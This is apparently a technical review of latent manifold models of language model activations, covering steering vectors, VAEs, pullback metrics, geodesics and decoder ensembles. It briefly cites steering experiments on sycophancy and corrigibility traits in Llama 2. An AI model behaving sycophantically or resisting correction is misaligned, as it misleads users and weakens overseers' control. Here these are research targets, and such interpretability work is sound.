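# Latent manifold models of language model activations and uncertainty about their geometry

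## Activation vectors, latent variables and two kinds of uncertainty

A latent manifold model of language model activations is a statistical model of the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. It describes how those numbers vary for one concept, such as power-seeking or the days of the week, using a surface with a few dimensions inside a space with thousands. Researchers fit such surfaces partly to learn how a network represents a concept, and partly to change the network's behaviour by moving its internal state along the surface instead of in a straight line. The fitting methods come from earlier work on generative models of images and biological data, where researchers already knew that training the same model twice on the same data can give two different descriptions of the data.

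### From prompts to a dataset of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries (*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, 2024). Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The number of entries is the same at every layer, which makes comparisons between layers more reliable, according to *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

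To study one concept, a researcher picks a layer, writes many prompts that show the concept and many that do not, runs the network on all of them and stores one vector from that layer for each prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used two-choice questions for this. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Each question enters the dataset twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter, and the researchers read the vector at the position of that letter. The two prompts differ by a single token, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what they share. Vectors at that position also separate by whether the letter is A or B, whatever the question is about, so the dataset has to vary which letter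 goes with the behaviour.

Fitting a surface takes more data than finding a direction. Earlier steering work used question sets with 200 to 300 examples per behaviour. To measure curvature, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, used a commercial language model to generate between 2,067 and 4,889 examples for each of eight attributes. They read activations from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, two small open models, because the concepts separate well at those layers. Studies also differ in which token positions they use. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, average the vectors over all the tokens of a response. A fitted surface therefore describes one concept at one layer, for one set of prompts and one method of extracting the vectors.

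### Concepts as directions

The simplest account of such a dataset is that the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and people have meant several things by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three readings:

- Differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" all lie along one common line.
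- A linear function of the vector predicts the concept's value (on the log-odds scale).
- Adding a fixed vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the linear representation hypothesis differently, into the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that the network's state is a sparse sum of representations. A curved model of a concept contradicts the first claim but can be compatible with the second.

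The usual way to estimate the direction is a difference of means. With $n$ pairs of activation vectors, $a_i^{+}$ from the prompt that shows the behaviour and $a_i^{-}$ from its partner,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right) = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

Steering replaces the activation vector $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ while the network runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In an early version of the method, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed $v$ as the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

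The method often works. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on the open model Qwen3-8B. By their criteria, 28 responded to steering, 24 were already strong in the unsteered model and gained little, and one was neither strong nor steerable. Failures like these are weak evidence of curvature, since a trait near its ceiling has little room to rise whatever the shape of the space.

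Computing a difference of means takes only averaging and subtraction, but measuring lengths and angles requires an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use this to separate the difference of means from principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them and so depends on the inner product. Park and colleagues had already shown that training does not determine a unique inner product. At the output, the network multiplies a context vector $\lambda$ with a word vector $\gamma$ to score each possible next word. Replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every next-word probability unchanged but generally changes the angles between vectors. Park and colleagues'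 argument concerns the network's output, but the issue also matters for latent manifolds, because the shape of a surface depends on lengths and angles, and therefore on the choice of inner product. The pullback metrics used for latent manifolds, which measure a step in one space by the length of its image in another, normally start by choosing Euclidean length in activation space.

### Manifolds and intrinsic dimension

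A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close. A curve looks like a line, so it has dimension one, and the surface of a ball looks like a plane, so it has dimension two. The corresponding quantity for data, which lie only near such a shape, is intrinsic dimension. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) describes it as the minimum number of coordinates needed to specify a data point approximately without loss of information.

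The days of the week are the standard example. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in order around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so it occupies only two of the thousands of available dimensions, and one angle gives each day's position on it. Engels and colleagues accept that this is still "linear" in one sense, because a low-dimensional flat subspace contains the circle. However, no single direction captures it. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The path around the circle has length 2.69 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

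In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered along the weekday circle and found that the network's behaviour changed in steps, with seven spots of low sensitivity that line up with the seven days. They also looked for anything that falls between these spots, but times of day, uncertainty about the day and natural text did not. The circle may therefore be a curve that observers draw through seven real points.

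Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension without fitting a surface at all. The common TwoNN estimator takes each data point and measures the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. On a $k$-dimensional sheet with even density, the number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^k$, and it follows that the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $t \geq 1$ with probability $t^{-k}$. The average of $\ln \mu$ is then $1/k$, which suggests the estimate

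$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Points along a curve give an average log ratio near 1, and points on a ten-dimensional sheet give about 0.1. In the six language models that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) covers, the estimated dimension starts at a moderate value and peaks in the middle layers. This estimate does not measure curvature, since a flat sheet and the surface of a ball are both two-dimensional, so describing the shape requires a model.

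### From probabilistic PCA to the variational autoencoder

A latent-variable model explains high-dimensional data by a few unobserved coordinates plus noise. The oldest one relevant here is probabilistic PCA. It assumes that each activation vector $x$, with $D$ entries, arises as

$$x = Wz + b + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_D).$$

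Here $z$ holds the $d$ latent coordinates, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. The matrix $W$ maps them into activation space, $b$ is the centre of the data, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with equal variance in every direction. Averaging over $z$ gives a Gaussian for $x$ with mean $b$ and covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. The points $Wz + b$ form a flat sheet. With $d = 2$ the model can fit the plane of the weekday circle, but its density is highest at the centre of that circle, where no weekday lies.

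Even in this simple model, the coordinates of $z$ are not unique. If we rotate $z$ and apply the opposite rotation inside $W$, the distribution of $x$ stays exactly the same. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) uses this model as its first example of a latent space that data determine only up to a family of transformations. For neural networks, that family is far larger than the set of rotations.

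The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the linear map $Wz + b$ by a neural network $f_\theta(z)$, the decoder. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, accordingly describe it as a generalisation of probabilistic PCA. The sheet can now bend, and the surface that $f_\theta$ traces out in activation space is the latent manifold. The price is that the probability of a data point, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, no longer has a formula one can evaluate. A second network, the encoder, gets round this. For each $x$ it gives a Gaussian guess $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ about which latent coordinates produced it, with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviations $s(x)$. Training then adjusts both networks to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Raval and colleagues write the objective for activation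 vectors as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\!\left[\lVert x - f_\theta(z)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

In each training step, the encoder turns an activation vector into the mean and spread of a Gaussian. The computer draws a random $z$ from that Gaussian, the decoder maps $z$ back to activation space, and the optimiser changes both networks slightly to lower the loss.

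The first term, the reconstruction error, pulls the surface towards the data. It adds up squared errors over all $D$ coordinates, so a coordinate that varies ten times as widely as another can contribute a hundred times as much. With only a few latent coordinates available, the fit uses them for whatever varies most across the prompts, which may be the concept but may also be the topic or the answer letter. The loss has no term for the concept and doesn't depend on what the language model does with the vector at later layers.

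The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's guess departs from the standard Gaussian that the model assumes for $z$. For Gaussians it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\right).$$

The KL term is zero only if the encoder outputs $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every activation vector, in which case $z$ carries no information. Encoding one coordinate with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the term. The term thus penalizes both precision and distance from the origin. This makes the codes of different prompts crowd together and overlap, so the decoder has to produce sensible vectors over a region of latent space instead of at isolated points.

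The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the noise around the surface has variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the exact lower bound corresponds to $\beta = 2\sigma^2$ in this form of the loss, so choosing $\beta$ amounts to choosing how far activation vectors may lie from the surface before the fit bends toward them. With $\beta$ near zero, the VAE behaves almost like a plain autoencoder, reconstructing closely but leaving the surface between prompts nearly unconstrained. With a large $\beta$, the encoder stops using some latent coordinates, which reduces the dimension of the surface. The right value also depends on the scale of the vectors at the chosen layer. Raval and colleagues vary $\beta$ during training (a KL warm-up) and give stability as the reason, but the warm-up probably affects the fitted shape as well.

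### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a latent coordinate $z$ tracks how formal a prompt is. Across a thousand prompts with $z$ close to 0, one entry of the activation vector averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average is known to within about 0.016. The entry for the next prompt at $z = 0$ will still probably differ from 2.0 by several tenths. This scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, and a million more prompts would not reduce it. The data contain no prompts at $z = 3$, and two decoders that fit the data equally well predict values of 1 and 4 for the entry there. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred prompts at $z = 3$ would remove most of it.

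The noise at $z = 0$ comes from everything else that differs between prompts of equal formality, because running the same prompt through the same network twice gives the same activation vector, apart from rounding. What counts as aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on how many latent coordinates the model has. A VAE can represent this noise with a decoder that outputs a variance as well as a mean. A single trained decoder does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because it is only one of the many decoders that fit the data.

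The usual remedy is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starts. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg treat the ensemble members as rough samples from the networks that remain plausible given the data, and describe this approximation as heuristic.

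Raval and colleagues train VAEs in this way on activation vectors and use the result to argue that activation spaces are curved. But when Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues retrained a latent-variable model from scratch on gene-expression data, both the latent coordinates and the straight-line distances between cell types changed. Even a surface that stayed the same across retrainings might describe only where the activations for the chosen prompts fall, so it is unclear how far a fitted surface can be trusted as a description of the network itself.

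## Measuring distance through a decoder, 2014 to 2018

When a VAE is trained on activation vectors, the straight-line distance between two prompts' latent codes is largely arbitrary. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) shows why with an example in two latent dimensions. The example rotates each code $z$ around the origin by $\sin(\pi\lVert z\rVert)$ radians, so the angle depends on the code's distance from the origin. If the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same data. The two models therefore fit equally well, but the distance between the codes $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ grows from 0.5 to 0.84. Hauberg concludes that straight lines and vector arithmetic in latent space are also arbitrary, and he attributes the cases where they work to luck or to unspecified aspects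 of the model.

The swirl does not move the decoded points, so distances measured in the space of the data, here activation space, stay the same.

### The pullback metric

Take a code $z$ and a small step $\Delta$ away from it. To first order, the decoder output changes linearly:

$$f(z+\Delta) \approx f(z) + J(z)\,\Delta.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the table of the decoder's slopes, with one row for each of the $D$ entries of the activation vector and one column for each of the $d$ latent coordinates. The squared length of the step in activation space is then

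$$\lVert f(z+\Delta) - f(z)\rVert^2 \approx \Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \Delta^\top G(z)\,\Delta, \qquad G = J^\top J.$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback metric. It has only $d \times d$ entries and varies from point to point. The idea goes back to Gauss's 1827 work on curved surfaces. *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2014) applied it to latent-variable models with an uncertain decoder.

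Changing the latent coordinates does not change the lengths. If new coordinates $h(z)$ have Jacobian $H$, the step becomes $H\Delta$ and the Jacobian of the matching decoder becomes $JH^{-1}$, so their product is still $J\Delta$.

The construction needs a smooth decoder and a meaningful distance in the output space, as *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out. Smooth activation functions such as tanh make the decoder smooth. A meaningful distance is harder to establish for language models, because using Euclidean length in activation space is itself a choice. The decoder must also have a non-zero slope in every latent direction. If a VAE has stopped using a coordinate, the corresponding column of $J$ is zero and any movement along that coordinate has zero length.

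### Length, energy and geodesics

Let $\gamma(t)$ be a curve in latent space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1 and velocity $\dot\gamma(t)$. Adding up small steps gives its length,

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma^\top G(\gamma)\,\dot\gamma}\;dt,$$

which is the ordinary length of the decoded curve in activation space. The geodesic between two codes is the shortest such curve. Minimising $L$ directly works poorly, since the length does not depend on how fast one travels along the curve and infinitely many versions of the same path tie. Researchers therefore minimise the curve energy,

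$$E(\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \dot\gamma^\top G(\gamma)\,\dot\gamma\;dt.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $E \geq L^2/2$, with equality only at constant speed. For example, covering three quarters of a path in the first half of the time does not change the length but raises the energy by 25%. So the curve of least energy is a shortest curve travelled at constant speed.

On a computer, one cuts the curve into $T$ pieces and replaces each velocity by a difference:

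$$E(\gamma) \approx \frac{T}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\lVert f\!\left(\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{t+1}{T}\right)\right) - f\!\left(\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)\right)\right\rVert^2.$$

This form doesn't need the Jacobian. The program fixes the two end codes and starts from the straight line between them. It decodes points along the line, adds up the squared distances between neighboring decoded points, and moves the intermediate codes by gradient descent until the sum stops falling.

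For example, the decoder $f(z) = (3\cos z,\, 3\sin z)$, with $z$ from 0 to $\pi$, traces a half-circle of radius 3. Its derivatives are $-3\sin z$ and $3\cos z$, so $G = 9\sin^2 z + 9\cos^2 z = 9$ everywhere, and each unit of $z$ covers 3 units of data space. The geodesic from one end to the other has length $3\pi \approx 9.42$, and the chord from $(3,0)$ to $(-3,0)$ has length 6, so the ratio of geodesic to chord is 1.57. Approximating the curve with two equal straight segments gives a length of 8.49, four give 9.18 and ten give 9.39, so a coarse discretisation underestimates both the length and the ratio.

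The straight decoder $f(z) = (3z, 0)$ also has $G = 9$. With a single latent coordinate, then, the metric alone can't distinguish a bent line from a straight one, but comparing the geodesic length with the chord can. Dividing the geodesic length by the latent distance $\pi$ instead of the chord gives 3 for both decoders. If we rescale $z$ to run from 0 to 1, this ratio becomes 9.42 for both, while the ratio to the chord stays at 1.57 for the half-circle and 1 for the straight line.

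Real decoders make the minimisation harder. Tosi and colleagues solved the differential equation that geodesics satisfy, an approach that Syrota and colleagues describe as generally unstable on learned manifolds. Another approach is to search for shortest paths on a grid over the latent space, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of latent coordinates. Most methods represent the curve by a few adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of a spline. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (Chen, Klushyn and colleagues, 2017) represents it with a small neural network. Optimisation can end at a curve that is only locally shortest. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues, 2022) uses a 10-by-10 grid for its synthetic data because splines often got stuck at such curves.

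### Holes in the data

With two latent coordinates, a path can leave the curve on which the data lie, which is impossible with only one. Suppose the data form a ring of radius 1 and the codes form a ring in the latent plane. The decoder also assigns an output to every point inside the latent ring, where there are no data. If these outputs form a flat disc, the straight path between opposite points has length 2 and the path around the ring has length 3.14, so the geodesic crosses the disc. To keep every geodesic on the ring, the metric inside the ring would have to be at least 2.47 times as large, which is the square of the ratio of these lengths.

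Hauberg tested this on 200 points from a circle, which he bent into three dimensions and then placed in a 1,000-dimensional space with added noise. He fixed the latent codes so that every model had the same ones, and the correct geodesics were circular arcs. The failures depended on how each decoder extrapolated:

- Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel falls back to a constant away from the data, so all its slopes there go to zero and travel is free. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports".
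- Adding a linear term to the kernel produces flat extrapolation, and the geodesics come out almost straight.
- An ordinary feed-forward network also gives almost straight geodesics.

More data would not fix this, because Hauberg's analysis of the kernel methods already assumes unlimited data without noise. With such data, they recover the right metric where the data lie, but in the gap their behaviour comes from the assumption that the decoder is smooth. Geodesics stay on the data only if the decoder's slopes in the gap are large, but regularisation favours small ones. Hauberg argues that with a single decoder, one has to give up either the correct geometry or a stable fit.

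His solution is to consider all the decoders that remain plausible given the data. They agree near the data and can differ widely in the gap, so model uncertainty indicates where the surface ends or has a hole. *Intrinsic Gaussian Process on Unknown Manifolds with Probabilistic Metrics* (2023) uses this idea to define the boundary of the learned manifold from the uncertainty of the mapping. But a gap in the data suggests a hole but doesn't establish one, because uncertainty there is equally high whether the network never produces such activation vectors or the researcher never wrote the prompts that would produce them.

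### The expected metric

If the decoder is uncertain, so is its Jacobian, and one can average the pullback metric over the plausible decoders. The entry of $G$ for latent coordinates $a$ and $b$ is a sum over outputs of products of slopes, $\sum_i J_{ia}J_{ib}$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}[J]^\top\mathbb{E}[J] + \sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathrm{Cov}(J_i),$$

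where $J_i$ is the row of slopes for output $i$. The first term is the metric of the mean decoder, and the second grows as the plausible decoders diverge. With one latent coordinate, one output and two decoders whose slopes are 1 and 3, the squared slopes average to $(1+9)/2 = 5$. The mean slope is 2, which alone would give 4, and the variance of the slopes supplies the missing 1.

The second term depends only on the decoders' slopes. If two decoders differ by the same constant everywhere, their slopes are equal and the term is zero, however large the constant.

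Tosi and colleagues derived this metric for the Gaussian process latent variable model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Once it is conditioned on data, its variance is small near the data points and returns to its prior value far from them. The slopes of a Gaussian process are also Gaussian, so the mean and covariance of $J$ have exact formulas. All outputs share one slope covariance $\Sigma_J$, so the second term is $D\,\Sigma_J$.

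In one of their tests, the data were 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. They decoded 50 images along a path between two codes and measured how far each was from the nearest real photograph. Images on the straight line were poor away from the ends, whereas errors on the geodesic were close to the model's average error on the photographs. This test is fairly easy, because a path that avoids uncertain regions stays near the training data almost by construction. Their motion-capture test, which used the joint positions of a person doing jumping jacks, is stronger because nothing in the model required limbs to keep their length. The length of the forearm changed drastically along the straight line but matched the true length well along the geodesic.

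On Hauberg's circle data, geodesics under the expected metric of a Gaussian process followed roughly circular arcs. He cautions that this works only if the data cover the manifold densely.

### A substitute for neural network decoders

Gaussian processes are expensive to compute on large datasets. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, carried the expected metric over to VAEs, using a decoder that outputs a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every entry:

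$$f(z) = \mu(z) + \sigma(z)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I_D).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The slope of output $i$ along coordinate $a$ is $\partial_a\mu_i + \varepsilon_i\,\partial_a\sigma_i$. When we multiply two such slopes and average over the noise, the mixed terms vanish because $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero, and $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to one. Summing over the outputs gives

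$$\mathbb{E}[G] = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

This derivation keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed while $z$ moves, but a VAE draws fresh noise for every data point. A sampled surface is therefore infinitely rough and has no Jacobian, as Hauberg and Pouplin et al. both point out. Hauberg suggests a cleaner interpretation, in which the formula is the ordinary pullback metric of the map from $z$ to the pair $(\mu(z), \sigma(z))$.

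The added term depends on the slope of $\sigma$, so a large but constant standard deviation contributes nothing. A standard network for $\sigma$ does not produce the required growth because it learns only where there are data. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that its values elsewhere were sometimes high and sometimes low. Hauberg compares this to measuring the temperature precisely at both poles and concluding, by smooth interpolation, that the temperature at the equator must be known precisely too.

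To force the variance to grow, Arvanitidis and colleagues model the inverse variance of each output with a radial basis function network, a weighted sum of bumps around centres $c_k$ in latent space:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(z)} = \sum_{k} w_k\, e^{-\lambda_k\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2} + \zeta.$$

The weights $w_k$ are positive, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers first train the encoder and the mean with the variance held fixed, then place the centres by clustering the latent codes, and finally fit the weights. Away from every centre, the bumps shrink towards zero and $\sigma$ rises steeply. With a single centre, $w = \lambda = 1$ and $\zeta$ negligible, one output adds about 2.7 to the metric at distance 1 from the centre, 218 at distance 2 and 73,000 at distance 3. Much further out, $\zeta$ dominates, $\sigma$ levels off and the added term falls back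 to zero, so its large values form a wall around the data. The width of the bumps scales with a number the researcher picks, so the wall's position and steepness are partly a choice.

Arvanitidis and colleagues tested the metric by clustering the codes of handwritten digit images, three digits at a time. Replacing straight-line distance with the new metric raised the accuracy score (F-measure) from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9. The comparison does not separate the metric's two terms, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variance. Hauberg's circle data can be used to isolate the effect of the variance, because his VAEs shared the same mean function. For each model he reported the correlation between the lengths of true and estimated geodesics, and the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between the two curves.

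| Model on the circle data | Correlation of lengths | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| VAE, radial basis function variance | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| VAE, ordinary variance network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| Autoencoder, mean only | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| Kernel regression, no uncertainty | 0.843 | 5.44 |

An ordinary variance network made almost no difference, but the radial basis function network cut the path error by more than two thirds. The correlations are nearly the same for all the autoencoder-based models, even though geodesics in two of them pass straight through the hole. Agreement on lengths is therefore weak evidence that a model's paths are correct.

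### Noise standing in for ignorance

Training fits $\sigma(z)$ to the scatter of the data around the mean, so $\sigma(z)$ captures aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose $\sigma$ for one output rises from 0.5 to 2.5 over one unit of latent space. The slope of 2 adds $2^2 = 4$ to the metric. This term would stay near 4 with more data, whereas epistemic uncertainty about the mean would go to zero.

The radial basis function network's formula makes it produce large values outside the data, regardless of what other decoders would have predicted there. Syrota and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic, and add that such heuristics tend to break down beyond a few latent dimensions. They use ensembles of decoders to estimate directly how much plausible decoders differ.

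How the metric treats the gaps also affects how curved a manifold appears. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) found "surprisingly little curvature" in VAEs trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, where straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics. Hauberg replied that this flatness is most likely an artefact, because the metric used only the decoder's mean. His circle experiment shows that the artefact can occur, but not that the face and house-number manifolds are curved.

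The opposite error can occur when the true surface is a flat sheet and the data leave a gap in the middle. The geodesic under the expected metric then goes around the gap, so it is longer than the chord even though the sheet is flat. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019) reports that curvature "increases dramatically" where paths cross regions in which the generator is uncertain. A long geodesic under the expected metric can reflect a curved surface, missing data or both, and to separate them one must also compute the length under the mean decoder.

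### Averaging lengths instead of metrics

The expected metric has another oddity, which *Expected path length on random manifolds* (Eklund and Hauberg, 2019) examines. It averages squared lengths and takes the root afterwards, so the length it assigns to a curve is not the average length. For the two decoders with slopes 1 and 3, a unit step has average length 2, but the expected metric gives $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Pouplin and colleagues proposed averaging the lengths themselves:

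$$\lVert v\rVert_F = \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{v^\top G\,v}\right] \;\leq\; \sqrt{v^\top\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,v}.$$

No inner product produces this norm, so it defines a Finsler metric, which generalises a Riemannian metric. At each point, the set of steps with length one is still convex, but it need not be an ellipse.

Writing $E_R$ for the energy of a curve under the expected metric and $E_F$ for its energy under the Finsler metric (both without the factor of one half), Pouplin and colleagues show that

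$$E_R(\gamma) - E_F(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}\left[\lVert\dot\gamma\rVert_G\right]dt.$$

Minimising energy under the expected metric penalises variance as well as length. On synthetic three-dimensional data, geodesics under the expected metric stayed near the data, while Finsler geodesics took shorter routes through empty regions. The Finsler metric is the more principled average, but using it lost some of the protection against crossing holes in the data that was the original reason for including uncertainty.

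The two norms nearly coincide in high dimensions. For a Gaussian process, Pouplin and colleagues bound their relative difference by an expression that is never larger than $1/D$, or about 0.02% for an activation vector with 4,096 entries. The geodesics under the two norms already agreed on single-cell data with 48 dimensions and font outlines with 256. The norms converge because the squared length of a step is a sum over many outputs. If the errors in those outputs are independent, they average out and the length hardly varies between plausible decoders, so it matters little whether one averages before or after taking the square root. Hauberg's proof that the metric becomes almost deterministic as $D$ grows relies on the same independence.

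Neural network decoders do not satisfy that assumption, because their outputs share hidden layers. Suppose one decoder has slope 1 in every output and another has slope 3 in every output. The average length of a unit step is then $2\sqrt{D}$, which is 11% less than the $\sqrt{5D}$ given by the expected metric, however many outputs there are. The Gaussian process result therefore does not guarantee that an expected metric computed from a few neural networks gives the average length, even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

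## Ensembles of decoders as a measure of uncertainty, 2017 to 2024

An ensemble of decoders gives a measure of uncertainty at every point in latent space, but the measure is useful only if the spread among a few trained networks reflects how much the data leave undetermined.

### Deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging

The method goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution and is trained with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest when the network outputs the true distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with approximate Bayesian methods on regression and classification benchmarks, and hoped the results would increase interest in non-Bayesian approaches.

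Whether ensembles really are non-Bayesian became a matter of dispute. Bayesian averaging starts from a prior distribution over the network's weights $\theta$, uses the data $\mathcal{D}$ to turn it into a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, and averages the predictions of all networks in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice one averages over $M$ networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m).$$

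An ensemble computes the same sum, but $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ are the final weights from $M$ training runs rather than random draws from the posterior.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles are a good form of Bayesian averaging because many separate regions of weight space fit the data well, and training runs from different starts end in different regions. Some explicitly Bayesian methods explore only one region. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an ensemble, like a Bayesian average, collapses onto a single solution as data accumulate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) is more reserved, describing the members as peaks of the posterior that carry no information about how wide the posterior is around each peak.

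Linear models are an exception, according to the same review, because their ensemble members do follow the posterior. For example, if $x_2$ is zero in all the data, gradient descent on the model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ fits $w_1$ and never changes $w_2$, so each member keeps its random initial value of $w_2$. If the initial values come from the prior, their spread matches the posterior exactly, because the data don't constrain $w_2$. If they come from a distribution half as wide, the ensemble shows only half the uncertainty it should. A nonlinear network also depends on its initial distribution, but it is much harder to work out which prior, if any, that distribution corresponds to.

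*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends ensembles through empirical Bayes, which uses the data to help choose the prior. A prior that makes the data as probable as possible puts all its mass on the best-fitting weights, and averaging over networks with those weights is then exactly Bayesian. But this justification applies equally to any mixture of best-fitting networks, including one network counted $M$ times, so it doesn't establish that random starts produce the right amount of disagreement.

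Ensembles have stronger support in practice than in theory. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) cites comparisons in which ensembles beat more complex Bayesian approximations at calibration and at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Those comparisons evaluate a network's predictions, but the expected metric depends on a decoder's slopes. Two decoders can have nearly the same outputs and still have different slopes if one oscillates slightly around the other.

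### Bootstrapped decoders in reinforcement learning

Before Syrota and colleagues published their 2024 paper, work on offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from a fixed log of past behaviour, had already used an ensemble of neural network decoders in the expected metric. But they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers had explored this metric only for Gaussian process decoders.

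In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) train a latent-variable model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An agent trained inside such a model can exploit the model's errors. To discourage this, Tennenholtz and Mannor reduce the reward by the average geodesic distance from the agent's current state and action to the nearest recorded state–action pairs.

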